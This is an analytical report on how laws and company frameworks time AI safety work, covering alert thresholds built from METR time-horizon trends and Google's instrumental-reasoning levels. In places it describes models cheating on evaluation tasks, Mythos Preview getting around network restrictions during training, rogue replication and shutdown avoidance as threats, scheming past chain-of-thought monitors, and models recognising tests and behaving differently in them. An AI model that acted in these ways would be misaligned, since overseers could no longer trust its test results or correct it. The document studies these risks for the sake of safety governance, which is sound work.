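Regular risk reports can cover models already in internal use, which is an advantage over a single review before release. But a report due on a fixed schedule does not delay a training run or a launch, so a developer can publish an accurate account of an unsolved problem on time while still using the model that has it. In practice, Anthropic does run some checks at decision points, including the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview before wider staff use. Under Version 2, a missing safeguard would have been a reason to stop, however good the accompanying report.

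### What European law adds

The European Union's rules come closest to a legal duty to have a finished safety argument. The AI Act, which is binding, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply.

The first deadline can fall during training. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the Act's threshold, which is based mainly on training compute. A signatory to the Code must then have its safety framework confirmed within four weeks. It must also run lighter evaluations at set points during development, which it can define by training compute, development stage or user access.

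The Code requires the full risk assessment and the Model Report before the developer puts the model on the EU market. In the report, the developer explains why the remaining risk is acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that justification, which are two of the main elements of a safety case. Signatories also commit to continue development, release or use only if they find the risk acceptable. This commitment formally covers all the decision points, but the Code requires a complete written justification only for the market launch, and developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

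OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets the European Code and California's SB 53. When OpenAI (2026) announced the document in May, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation for managing its most serious risks and included some practices that go beyond the law.

The legal document applies to harm above 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, a much lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's own policy, the Preparedness Framework. But its timing rules are looser. It covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, "in some cases", models it has deployed internally, where the risk is that a model circumvents oversight. OpenAI evaluates models before deployment and will not deploy one whose remaining risk is too high. If the risk is acceptable, the company may also approve continued development and internal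 use. The top tier for cyberattacks has almost the same wording as the framework's Critical threshold, but omits the promise to halt development.

The lighter evaluations differ in the same way. OpenAI might run one, for example, when it releases an updated model or has reason to think that a model's risk has materially changed. Neither is a fixed point in a training run. A developer that waits for signs of changed risk could miss them, a weakness that the Code's fixed points would address.

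After release, OpenAI updates its report if something materially undermines the original justification, such as further training, deeper integration into the company's systems or a serious incident. It also checks every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. It makes exceptions if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. The one-month exception avoids paperwork on a model that is about to be replaced, but it also allows the old model's justification to go without an update while people are still using the model.

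### What American law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that includes a summary of its risk assessments. After release, it must report any critical safety incident within 15 days.

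California's law also covers internal use. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively in-house, and the developer must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use. But the state does not approve deployments or judge whether the safeguards are good enough. A company could therefore comply with the law by publishing and following a framework that requires very little before internal use.

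That last condition has some force because a developer can face a penalty for breaking its own published framework. OpenAI's published framework for SB 53, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, predates the blocking alignment evaluation and does not mention it. A company that wants outsiders to be able to hold it to a new check would need to add the check to the framework that the law covers.

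New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). The 72-hour deadline helps the authorities respond after an incident, but it doesn't make developers complete safety work any earlier.

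Illinois goes further with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor could find out whether a company carried out the reviews it had promised. Because companies release new models several times a year, a yearly audit would come too late to prevent a bad decision to deploy, but the prospect of one gives a company a reason to keep proper records when it makes these decisions.

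A federal executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the result works like licensing anyway. Its evidence is that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and that OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

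If Lawfare is right, the federal government can delay a release more directly than any of the three states can. But early access for officials does not oblige the developer to have a complete safety case when the 30 days begin. That access also comes after training, and probably after months of internal use, so it leaves the earlier decisions to the companies.

OpenAI wants more binding rules. Lehane writes that "frontier laboratories largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks" and calls on Congress to pass mandatory requirements based on capability, including common testing and independent assessment. The company supported all three state laws. It also wants governments to agree on when development should slow or stop, which disclosure laws barely address.

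### The requirements side by side

The table lists the requirements by decision point. It leaves out Anthropic's version 3, whose main deadlines follow the calendar, and the New York and Illinois laws, which do not take effect until 2027.

| Decision point | OpenAI | Google | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting or continuing training | Security controls for a High model. Safeguards as well for a Critical model, or a halt. Since August 2026, monitoring of training with tools for models at Sol's level or above. | Adequate security for the weights once a model reaches a threshold. No deployment safeguards. | Framework within four weeks of notification. Lighter evaluations at set points. Development continues only if the developer finds the risk acceptable. | A published framework, with no separate review of the run. |
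| Internal deployment | Since 2026, a safety review with alignment tests before use outside isolation. For a High cyber model, misalignment safeguards before large-scale use. | No deployment safeguards for misuse. For research ability and loss of control, a risk review before high-risk uses, with a safety case at a critical level. | Use only if the developer finds the risk acceptable. | A described process for deciding on extensive use. Regular risk summaries to the state. |
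| External release | Capabilities Report. For a High or Critical model, a Safeguards Report and sufficient safeguards. | Capability assessment and, at a threshold, a risk review, with a safety case at a critical level. | Full risk assessment and Model Report with a justification. | Transparency report with a summary of risk assessments. |
| After release | Investigation of misuse and failed safeguards. | Monitoring. Material changes to a safety case go back for review. | Updated report if the justification weakens. Six-month check for the most capable models. | Critical incident reports within 15 days. |

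Only the row for external release has a document due about a particular model in every column. For training, the two companies rely mostly on security and monitoring, and neither generally requires a complete safety case before a run begins. OpenAI comes closest with Critical models, for which an unfinished standard is supposed to stop development.

The columns also differ in what a missing document means. Google has promised to hold a deployment until its governance body accepts any required safety case. A developer that has not published its transparency report has broken Californian law, but publishing the report would cure the breach even if the report described serious unsolved risks. The European Code is in between, because a signatory must conclude that the risk is acceptable and defend that conclusion to a regulator.

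### How complete the policies are

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the published policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. The companies scored between 8 and 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent.

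Even combined, the strongest ideas available at the time met only about half of the standard. The grades may be low partly because the standard comes from older industries, which have had decades of accidents and regulation from which to develop their methods. The grades also cover only written policies, and a company might do more than it has written down, as OpenAI now does with its alignment evaluation, or less. The grades predate Google's version 3.1, Anthropic's version 3 and OpenAI's 2026 changes.

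Companies generally failed to specify the capability thresholds at which they would pause development, a nearly universal gap that bears directly on deadlines. This is compatible with METR's finding that conditions for halting development are a common element of these policies, because METR was recording whether companies make such a commitment at all. A company can promise to stop if a dangerous ability arrives before the safeguards do, without specifying which test result would make it stop or which safeguards would let it start again.

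## How much warning a developer needs, and what to do when tests are inconclusive

An alert threshold is a test result, set below a dangerous capability threshold, which indicates that models may soon reach that threshold. To choose the result at which it will act, a company has to work backwards from the capability threshold, allowing for the months it needs to finish its safeguards. The distance between the two thresholds is the safety margin. Lead time is the time between the first warning and a model reaching the capability threshold. A margin that gives a year of lead time when models improve slowly may give only a few months when they improve quickly.

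### Deriving the alert threshold

Suppose ability on some measure doubles every *d* months. The developer tests its best model every *I* months, takes *R* months to assess the results, and then needs *S* months to finish the safeguards and the safety case.

In the worst case, a model scores just below the alert threshold, *A*, so the developer carries on as before. The developer tests again *I* months later, spends *R* months confirming that the model has passed *A*, and spends *S* more months finishing the work. By then, ability has grown by a factor of 2^((I + R + S)/d).

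The tests may also understate what the model can do, for example because the testers prompted it badly. If its true ability could be *e* times the measured one, the model that scored just below *A* may really have been at e × A. The work finishes before models reach the capability threshold, *T*, only if

e × A × 2^((I + R + S)/d) ≤ T

so the highest safe alert threshold is

A = T / (e × 2^((I + R + S)/d))

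The formula applies compound growth in reverse. Every extra *d* months of delay halves the alert threshold, as does doubling *e*. A test that misses half of a model's ability therefore shortens the developer's warning by one doubling time.

### An example in hours of work

The formula needs a measure of ability that grows at a fairly steady rate. The best-known candidate is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined as the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. They timed professionals on most of a set of 170 tasks, mainly in software and machine learning, using more than 800 human attempts. They had the models try the same tasks, fitted a curve to each model's success rate against task length, and found the length at which the curve crossed 50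 percent. The time horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from 2025. Over the whole period, it doubled about every seven months.

Suppose the capability threshold is 160 hours, or four 40-hour weeks, a number chosen only for illustration. The developer tests every three months, takes one month to assess the results and needs six months to finish its safeguards and safety case. Its tests are accurate, so *e* is 1. If ability doubles every seven months, it grows 2.7-fold over those ten months, so the alert threshold is about 59 hours.

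By November 2026, the estimated doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months, according to METR's latest survey of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). At that pace, ability grows almost sevenfold in ten months, and the alert threshold drops to about 23 hours. The survey found that public models already reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. This is above the alert threshold, so a developer with this threshold and these delays should already have started work.

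The developer would still have time. Growing from 27 hours to 160 takes a little over nine months at the current pace, and assessing the result and finishing the work takes seven. But if the developer waited three months for another test before deciding, it would be about a month short.

Suppose the tests miss half of the model's ability, so *e* is 2. The alert threshold falls to about 12 hours, or 30 hours with the older doubling time. The model that scored 27 hours is really at 54 hours, fewer than six months from the capability threshold, and the developer is already more than a month late.

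Using an out-of-date doubling time can do as much damage. If the developer set its alert at 59 hours in 2025 and its models then improved at the 2026 pace, they would go from 59 hours to 160 in about five months. The developer would be about two months late even if it tested a model at exactly 59 hours, and nearly five months late if the previous test came just before its models reached that level.

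Shortening any of the delays lets a developer raise its alert threshold and avoid acting too soon. In the example with a 3.6-month doubling time, testing monthly instead of quarterly raises the threshold from 23 hours to 34. Halving the time needed for safeguards raises it to 42. If the safeguards and the safety case were finished in advance, the only remaining delays would be the testing interval and the assessment, and the threshold could rise to 74 hours.

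The assessment is harder to speed up. The roughly 1,000 runs in one of METR's time horizon evaluations should take about a day in theory, according to its running page of measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In practice, the process typically takes at least one to two weeks because the software breaks, some tasks need fixing, and reviewers have to check whether the model cheated. When METR evaluated OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, OpenAI told METR on the ninth day that a bug might have affected the results and that it should ideally rerun the tests. METR shared a preliminary report two days later. A month for *R* allows time for such problems and for a committee to read the report.

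### How far to trust the inputs

The estimated doubling time depends on which years are included. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the measurements in January with 228 tasks. The doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for models released since 2024. The table shows how each estimate changes the alert threshold in the example.

| Doubling time | Estimate | Alert threshold, e = 1 | Alert threshold, e = 2 |
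|---|---|---|---|
| About 7 months | Kwa and colleagues, models from 2019 to 2025 | 59 hours | 30 hours |
| 131 days | METR, models since 2023 | 32 hours | 16 hours |
| About 3.6 months | Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | 23 hours | 12 hours |
| 89 days | METR, models since 2024 | 15 hours | 7 hours |

The choice of tasks also affects the estimate. METR's new task set raised the estimate of GPT-5's time horizon by 55 percent and lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent. These changes made progress since 2023 look about 20 percent faster.

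Even so, the doubling time is easier to estimate than any one model's horizon, because a task set that is too easy or too hard shifts all the models' horizons together. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The formula's estimate of *d* is therefore more reliable than its estimate of *e*.

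METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how large *e* can be. The headline time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes. For that estimate, METR counted 14 runs as failures because the model cheated, and kept seven tasks that turned out to have problems. When METR counted the cheating runs as successes and dropped the seven tasks, the horizon nearly doubled, to about 5 hours 15 minutes. The second estimate is deliberately generous to the model, and most people would agree that cheating should not count. Still, a developer worried about what a model could do with fewer obstacles might want to set *e* at around 2 for this reason alone.

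Other corrections would lower the estimates instead. The human times for the longest tasks are often guesses, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for this noise could cut the strongest models' horizons by about 30 percent, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60 percent.

The gap between tests and ordinary work may be much larger than any of this. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the dangerous activity resembles messy research work, the tests overstate ability, *e* is well below 1, and the alert thresholds in the table are far too low. The objection is weaker for hacking,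 because an attacker can usually tell at once whether a break-in worked, which makes hacking more like a benchmark task than research is. A developer would need a separate *e* for each kind of harm, and nobody has measured most of them.

### Thresholds that do not follow the clock

The example assumes that danger begins at a certain time horizon, which may be false. The thresholds for biological weapons concern advice to a novice, which can't be converted into hours of software work. A model might give excellent advice about a pathogen while failing at a long programming task, or the reverse.

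The method does not depend on time horizons, though. A developer can take any score with a predictable trend, estimate what the score will be *I + R + S* months before it reaches the threshold, and set the alert at that value. Finding a predictable trend is the difficult part. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found acceleration on three of its four measures, mostly in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers automatically in both fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Abilities that are harder to check may not have sped up as much, so a doubling time from software tasks could be badly wrong for biology.

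A time horizon also averages over tasks of very uneven difficulty. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A model with a measured horizon of 27 hours may therefore already manage some tasks that take people 160 hours, and a developer should want to know whether these include the dangerous ones.

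The success rate matters too. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons at 80 percent success were four to six times shorter than those at 50 percent. A criminal who can freely retry an attack might need only occasional success, while a model trying to sabotage its developer unnoticed would need to be much more reliable. The threshold has to specify which of these threats it covers.

Another assumption is that growth is smooth. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the range between 2 and 30 minutes, the relation was close to the one METR had assumed, so this problem doesn't affect the example if the pattern holds for much longer tasks. METR has few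 tasks long enough to test whether it does.

Growth can also speed up during the lead time, because AI now does part of the research that produces the next model. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it has historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. A developer that expects the acceleration to continue should use a shorter doubling time than the latest one measured.

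A single model can also jump above the trend. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of around five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the expected increase over that period was about 60 percent. Some of the difference may be measurement error, but a developer can't assume that. The simplest protection is to divide the alert threshold again by the largest jump above trend seen so far. Testing during training also helps, because a single training run can take a model from below the alert threshold to above the capability threshold before the next scheduled test.

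### How often to test

Early company policies set the testing interval in both computing power and months. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy required a test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) and also every three months. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for a test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Both companies designed the tests to give a warning somewhat below the dangerous level, because capabilities could grow between tests.

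A compute rule and a calendar rule each catch improvements that the other misses. If a company suddenly uses far more computing power, its models' abilities could double several times within three months, and a compute rule makes it test sooner. But a model can improve with no new pretraining, as people find better prompts, give it tools such as a web browser or a code editor, or train it further on particular tasks. A rule based on pretraining compute would miss most of these improvements. As developers get more of their improvements from post-training, the calendar rule becomes more important than the compute rule.

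In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the calendar interval to six months' worth of improvement in fine-tuning and elicitation. Testers with more time can elicit more from a model, which brings *e* closer to 1, but a longer interval also allows more growth between tests. Moving from three months to six lets the time horizon grow by an additional factor of 1.35 if it doubles every seven months, or 1.8 if it doubles every 3.6 months. The longer interval is worthwhile only if the better tests reduce *e* by a larger factor than that, which was easier in 2024 than it is now.

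When tests are tied to release, like Google's full assessment, *I* is the gap between releases plus the time the company uses a new model in-house first. That can work when releases are frequent, but it works badly for a model like Mythos Preview, which never had a general release.

### METR's forecasts of safety some months ahead

A developer sets an alert threshold by working back from the dangerous level of capability. In 2025 METR instead started from a tested model and argued that its near successors would also be safe. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), its assessment of GPT-5 covered that model and "near-future models".

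The assessment covered sabotage of an AI developer by its own models, along with two dangers that METR sees as possible steps towards AI taking control from humanity. The first is AI speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold. The second is rogue replication, in which an AI system gets and keeps the resources it needs to run independently of people and avoids shutdown. METR concluded that further incremental development beyond GPT-5 was unlikely to bring about either danger. It defined "incremental" as an improvement no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5. The conclusion was somewhat circular because it covered only models that were not much better, and it had no end date. METR acknowledged the problem three months later in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, where it based its argument on a fixed period of six months instead.

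For that second argument, METR estimated a range of growth rates for OpenAI's models and a range for the new model's current horizon. It projected each combination forward from 60 days before the release date, because OpenAI might have had a similar model in-house by then. As its worst case, METR took the value that only 2.5 percent of the projections exceeded, which was a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought that most reasonable ways of doing the calculation would give a horizon below 20 hours.

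METR then had to explain why a 20-hour horizon would be safe. An agent at that level would still fail at least half the time on tasks such as rebuilding a Flash game by playing it. Agents also did worse in real settings than in tests. Some that could solve hour-long programming problems made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. A tenfold speed-up would require nearly complete automation, because checking AI-written code often takes a person more than a tenth of the time needed to write it. These reasons are sensible, but METR never specified the horizon at which they would stop holding. The report sets an upper limit on ability but leaves *T* open, so nobody can calculate the margin from it.

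The argument also relied on information from OpenAI. For example, OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any technique known to drastically improve the model's performance, and that training had not pressured the model to hide its reasoning. METR did not independently verify these statements. It also excluded algorithmic breakthroughs and unusually large increases in computing power, which are the events most likely to make a forecast wrong.

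Later measurements partly support the GPT-5 forecast and cast some doubt on the other one. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out three months after GPT-5 with a horizon only about 18 percent longer, well within the increase METR had allowed for. By February 2026, however, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). On that estimate, the best public model had nearly reached the worst case for April two months early. The comparison is imperfect, because METR's forecast was about OpenAI's models, whereas Opus 4.6 is Anthropic's, and METR had changed its task set in between.

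In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. That is below the 20-hour limit in its own safety argument, so an outside evaluator would have had difficulty telling a model just under the limit from one far beyond it.

The conclusion about risk seems to have held up better than the numbers. A year later, METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. That is far less than tenfold, although it is a broader measure than the productivity of individual researchers.

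Cotra, who works at METR, had a similar experience with a personal forecast. In January 2026, Cotra's median prediction for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. After the Opus 4.6 result, Cotra called this much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. The 27 hours that METR reported in November is far closer to the first forecast, but METR measured it on harder tasks, so the comparison is rough. A single noisy result can push a forecast too far in either direction. When setting an alert, underestimating the pace is the more serious error, so a developer should plan for the faster end of the range.

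### Shown, or not ruled out?

Suppose a developer with an alert threshold of 23 hours had tested Opus 4.6. The best estimate, 12 hours, is below the threshold, but the upper end of the confidence interval, 66 hours, is above it. The developer has to decide whether to act only if a test shows the ability, or also if the test fails to rule it out.

Requiring a developer to act only on a demonstrated ability rewards bad testing, although it does let the developer point to evidence. A company that prompts its models lazily, or uses tests that are too hard to measure anything useful, will rarely find a dangerous ability and so will rarely have to act. If the company must act unless it can rule the ability out, good tests save it money. That rule also fits the burden of proof in a safety case, and it works better for models that recognise tests and might hold back.

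The May 2025 release of Claude Opus 4 is the clearest example. Anthropic's policy at the time required stronger protections if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company had not settled whether Opus 4 could give dangerous help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic therefore released the model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its first use of that standard.

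Anthropic used separate AI classifiers to monitor what users asked and what the model answered, and to block a narrow class of dangerous material as it appeared. It also paid outsiders to find jailbreaks and looked for signs of new ones. It protected the weights with more than 100 security controls, mainly against sophisticated attackers who do not work for a government. One of them limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Because the files are so large, this gives the company more time to notice a theft.

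Anthropic could do this on time because it had started before it was required to. When it released Claude Sonnet 3.7, earlier in 2025, it judged that the model did not need ASL-3 but said that one of its next models might. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it took steps to implement the standard in anticipation of those models. The warning served as an alert threshold, although Anthropic had attached no formula to it. If the company had waited for inconclusive results on Opus 4, it would have had to delay the release or go ahead with weaker protections.

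The announcement called the release a "precautionary and provisional action". One commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a critical forum post, was confused about how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that the company treats as if it had. Users and thieves face the same protections in both cases. The difference is that Anthropic reserved the right to remove or adjust the provisional protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

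OpenAI has applied similar reasoning. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, as High in biology, and in February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in cybersecurity. In both cases the company said it had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold and was taking a precautionary approach. Only the cybersecurity rating triggered OpenAI's rule on misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use.

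To be useful, a "cannot rule out" rule has to state a level of confidence, because otherwise it applies to everything. If the developer in the example used the upper end of the Opus 4.6 interval as its standard, *e* would be about 5.5 and the alert threshold would be about four hours, which Opus 4.5 had already passed in 2025. Anthropic's phrase "sufficiently far below" did not specify a level of confidence.

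Better tests are the other way to narrow the range. With METR's old task set, the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central estimate. It fell to 2.3 times after METR more than doubled the number of tasks that take at least eight hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that would give a developer that uses the upper end to decide when to act more than three extra months. The tests could be improved further, since people had completed timed attempts at only five of the 31 long tasks and many of the human times were estimates.

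### Weighing false alarms against late ones

A developer can calculate how likely a dangerous ability must be before safeguards are justified. Let *p* be the chance that the model has the ability, *F* the loss from applying safeguards to a model that did not need them, and *L* the expected harm from leaving a dangerous model without them. Applying safeguards is better on average when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × F, or when *p* is greater than F / (F + L). If *L* is 99 times *F*, the developer should act whenever *p* is above 1 percent. This assumes that the safeguards prevent the harm completely. If they prevent only part of it, the developer should require a somewhat higher chance.

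Nobody knows these values precisely, but *F* clearly depends on the safeguard. Anthropic kept it low for Opus 4. The classifiers added only moderate computing costs, and they targeted extended help with weapons rather than single facts anyone can look up, such as the formula for sarin. Anthropic admitted that they might still occasionally block legitimate questions. *F* is higher for the same approach in cybersecurity, because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as people who attack them. It is higher still for delaying a release, and may be highest for stopping a large training run.

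The standard of proof should therefore depend on the response. An alert based on weak evidence is enough to start work on a safeguard, because starting takes few resources. Turning on existing safeguards is reasonable when the developer can't rule out a dangerous capability, since it can turn off an unnecessary filter within a day. Stopping a run for months needs better evidence, unless the possible harm is so large or so hard to reverse that even a small chance of it justifies the delay. Theft of the weights is hard to reverse because the developer can't get back a stolen model.

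False alarms also do less visible harm. If a company rates every new model as High to be safe, staff and the public can no longer tell from the rating which models are unusually dangerous, and they may take the next warning less seriously. A company could still reasonably do this once its models are so close to a threshold that no practical test can show they haven't crossed it. Permanent safeguards are then simpler than making a new safety argument for each release, and the company can focus its testing on the next threshold up.

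Precaution becomes much more burdensome at that next threshold. When Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, it also had to rule out the need for the level above. A developer that can't rule out the higher level and has no safeguards ready for it can only hold the model back while it builds them. OpenAI was in roughly that position with Astra in August 2026.

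## What should be ready before advanced instrumental reasoning and automated AI research

An alert threshold is useful only while test results reflect what a model would do outside the test. That could stop being true if models can recognise tests and behave differently in them, or if AI systems take over the research that produces the results. A developer that waited for either ability to arrive would have to write its safety case from evidence it could no longer trust without further checks.

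### What instrumental reasoning is

Instrumental reasoning means working out which intermediate steps, such as gaining access or avoiding correction, would serve a goal. In a loose sense this includes all planning, but Google's safety framework uses the term more narrowly, for reasoning about the model's own situation. The framework doesn't define the term by itself, but describes two abilities that the reasoning makes possible. In the framework, situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting in which the model is running, and stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight.

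A model is planning when it reads a program, finds a mistake and corrects it. It is also reasoning about its own access if it works out that testing the correction requires a password and that the engineer on duty could provide one. Asking the engineer is harmless, and a good assistant ought to think of it, but the same ability would let a model work out that it could take the password without asking.

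Scheming requires more than this ability. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, a paper from Google DeepMind, describes scheming as knowingly and deceptively pursuing an objective that conflicts with the developer's, and treats stealth and situational awareness as prerequisites. A model could have both without having such an objective. For example, when Mythos Preview got around network restrictions during training, Anthropic saw it use the access only to finish its assigned task. A model could also have a harmful goal but pursue it too clumsily to get past the first check.

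Google based its thresholds on a model's abilities rather than its goals. This makes sense for an early warning, because a test can show that a model has an ability, but no single test can rule out a bad goal. A model would also need the ability before it could pursue a bad goal undetected.

### Google's two levels and what replaced them

The two levels appeared in version 2 of the framework, in February 2025, in a section on AI systems that purposefully undermine human control. Google expressed no opinion on how likely such systems were.

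A model reaches Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 if its stealth and situational awareness are good enough that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". For high-stakes deployments at this level, Google planned to use an automated monitor as a safeguard. It would read the model's chain of thought, the working notes in which it reasons before answering, and look for signs that the model was using its reasoning illicitly. A model reaches Level 2 if Google cannot rule out this danger even when the notes and other relevant outputs are monitored. Google listed safeguards for that level as "future work".

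Google linked the levels to two safety cases. The first is an inability argument that the model is below Level 1 and so could not substantially undermine human control. The second is a control argument that the monitor would catch malicious behaviour. Testers support this second argument with a control evaluation, in which they attack the safeguards as a hostile model might. A model reaches Level 2 when neither argument still works.

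Level 2 therefore depends on the monitor as well as the model. A better monitor would raise the capability a model needs to reach Level 2, and a monitor that failed a second round of attacks would lower it, even if the model had not changed. Google would also have no warning, because it would learn that a model was at Level 2 only when the monitor failed its evaluation. At that point it would need the safeguards that it had left to future research. To have them in time, it would have to finish a third kind of safety case while the second still worked.

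Seven months later, in version 3, Google called the levels "exploratory and intended for illustration only", explaining that the approach was new and would probably change a lot. It therefore gave no criteria for deciding when the risk from a model at either level would be acceptable, and it recommended no level of security for the weights. It also described monitoring the chain of thought as "one possible mitigation", whereas in version 2 it had believed this was an effective safeguard at Level 1. Google was frank about how immature the field was, but without criteria the levels cannot be used to delay a deployment.

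Version 3.1, from April 2026, turned part of the illustration into a rule. Google dropped Level 2 and kept the definition of Level 1 almost word for word, but renamed it the Stealth and Situational Awareness level and made it one of the lower "tracked" levels. Once a model reaches that level, Google periodically assesses the remaining risk of misalignment. Before external or high-risk internal deployment, Google must find either that safeguards have made the risk acceptable or that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous.

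This is better than having no criteria. But a tracked level requires no safety case, and Google defines alert thresholds only for its critical levels. Google will now add chain-of-thought monitoring if the risk from internal use would otherwise be unacceptable. The second way of satisfying the rule also relies on evidence about how the model tends to behave, which is the evidence most likely to be unreliable if the model can recognise a test.

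On the danger that Level 2 described, Google now says that misalignment may become severe at its two AI research levels, where it does require a safety case. That is reasonable if a model would need strong research abilities to do severe harm by evading oversight. But a very stealthy model with only moderate research ability would fall under the lighter rules.

In *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, Rijo (2026) counts four editions of the framework in 23 months and reports that version 3.1 was still the newest in late September. Each of the last three editions treated instrumental reasoning differently, so a developer planning a year ahead could not have known which requirement it would have to meet.

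### How test recognition weakens the evidence

The argument for finishing this work early has three steps:

1. Past the threshold, a model can tell a test from real use and behave differently in the two.
2. Good behaviour in a test is then weaker evidence of good behaviour in real use.
3. The developer should therefore gather its evidence and prove its methods while it can still trust the tests.

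The first step requires only that the model could behave differently when tested. A model that always behaves well would pass the test, but so would one that recognised the test and behaved well only because of it. Bad behaviour in a test is still informative.

Some arithmetic shows how much evidence the developer loses. Suppose it thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its new model would misbehave seriously in real use, and its test catches 90 percent of such models if they do not recognise it. A well-behaved model always passes. Let *r* be the chance that a misbehaving model recognises the test and behaves well because of it. Such a model passes with probability

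1 − 0.9 × (1 − r)

A pass lowers the developer's estimate from 5 percent to about 0.5 percent if *r* is zero, to 1.9 percent if *r* is 29 percent, and only to 4.6 percent if *r* is 90 percent.

The middle value comes from a measurement of something similar. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 percent of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. The rate was higher in scenarios about resisting shutdown, working with a lot of autonomy and discovering unethical information.

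The 29 percent figure is not an estimate of *r*, because a model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. The figure also covers only test sessions. To behave differently in tests, a model would have to suspect a test more often there than in ordinary work, and one that always suspected a test might behave well in both. A developer therefore also needs the rate from real use before it can judge how far to trust its tests.

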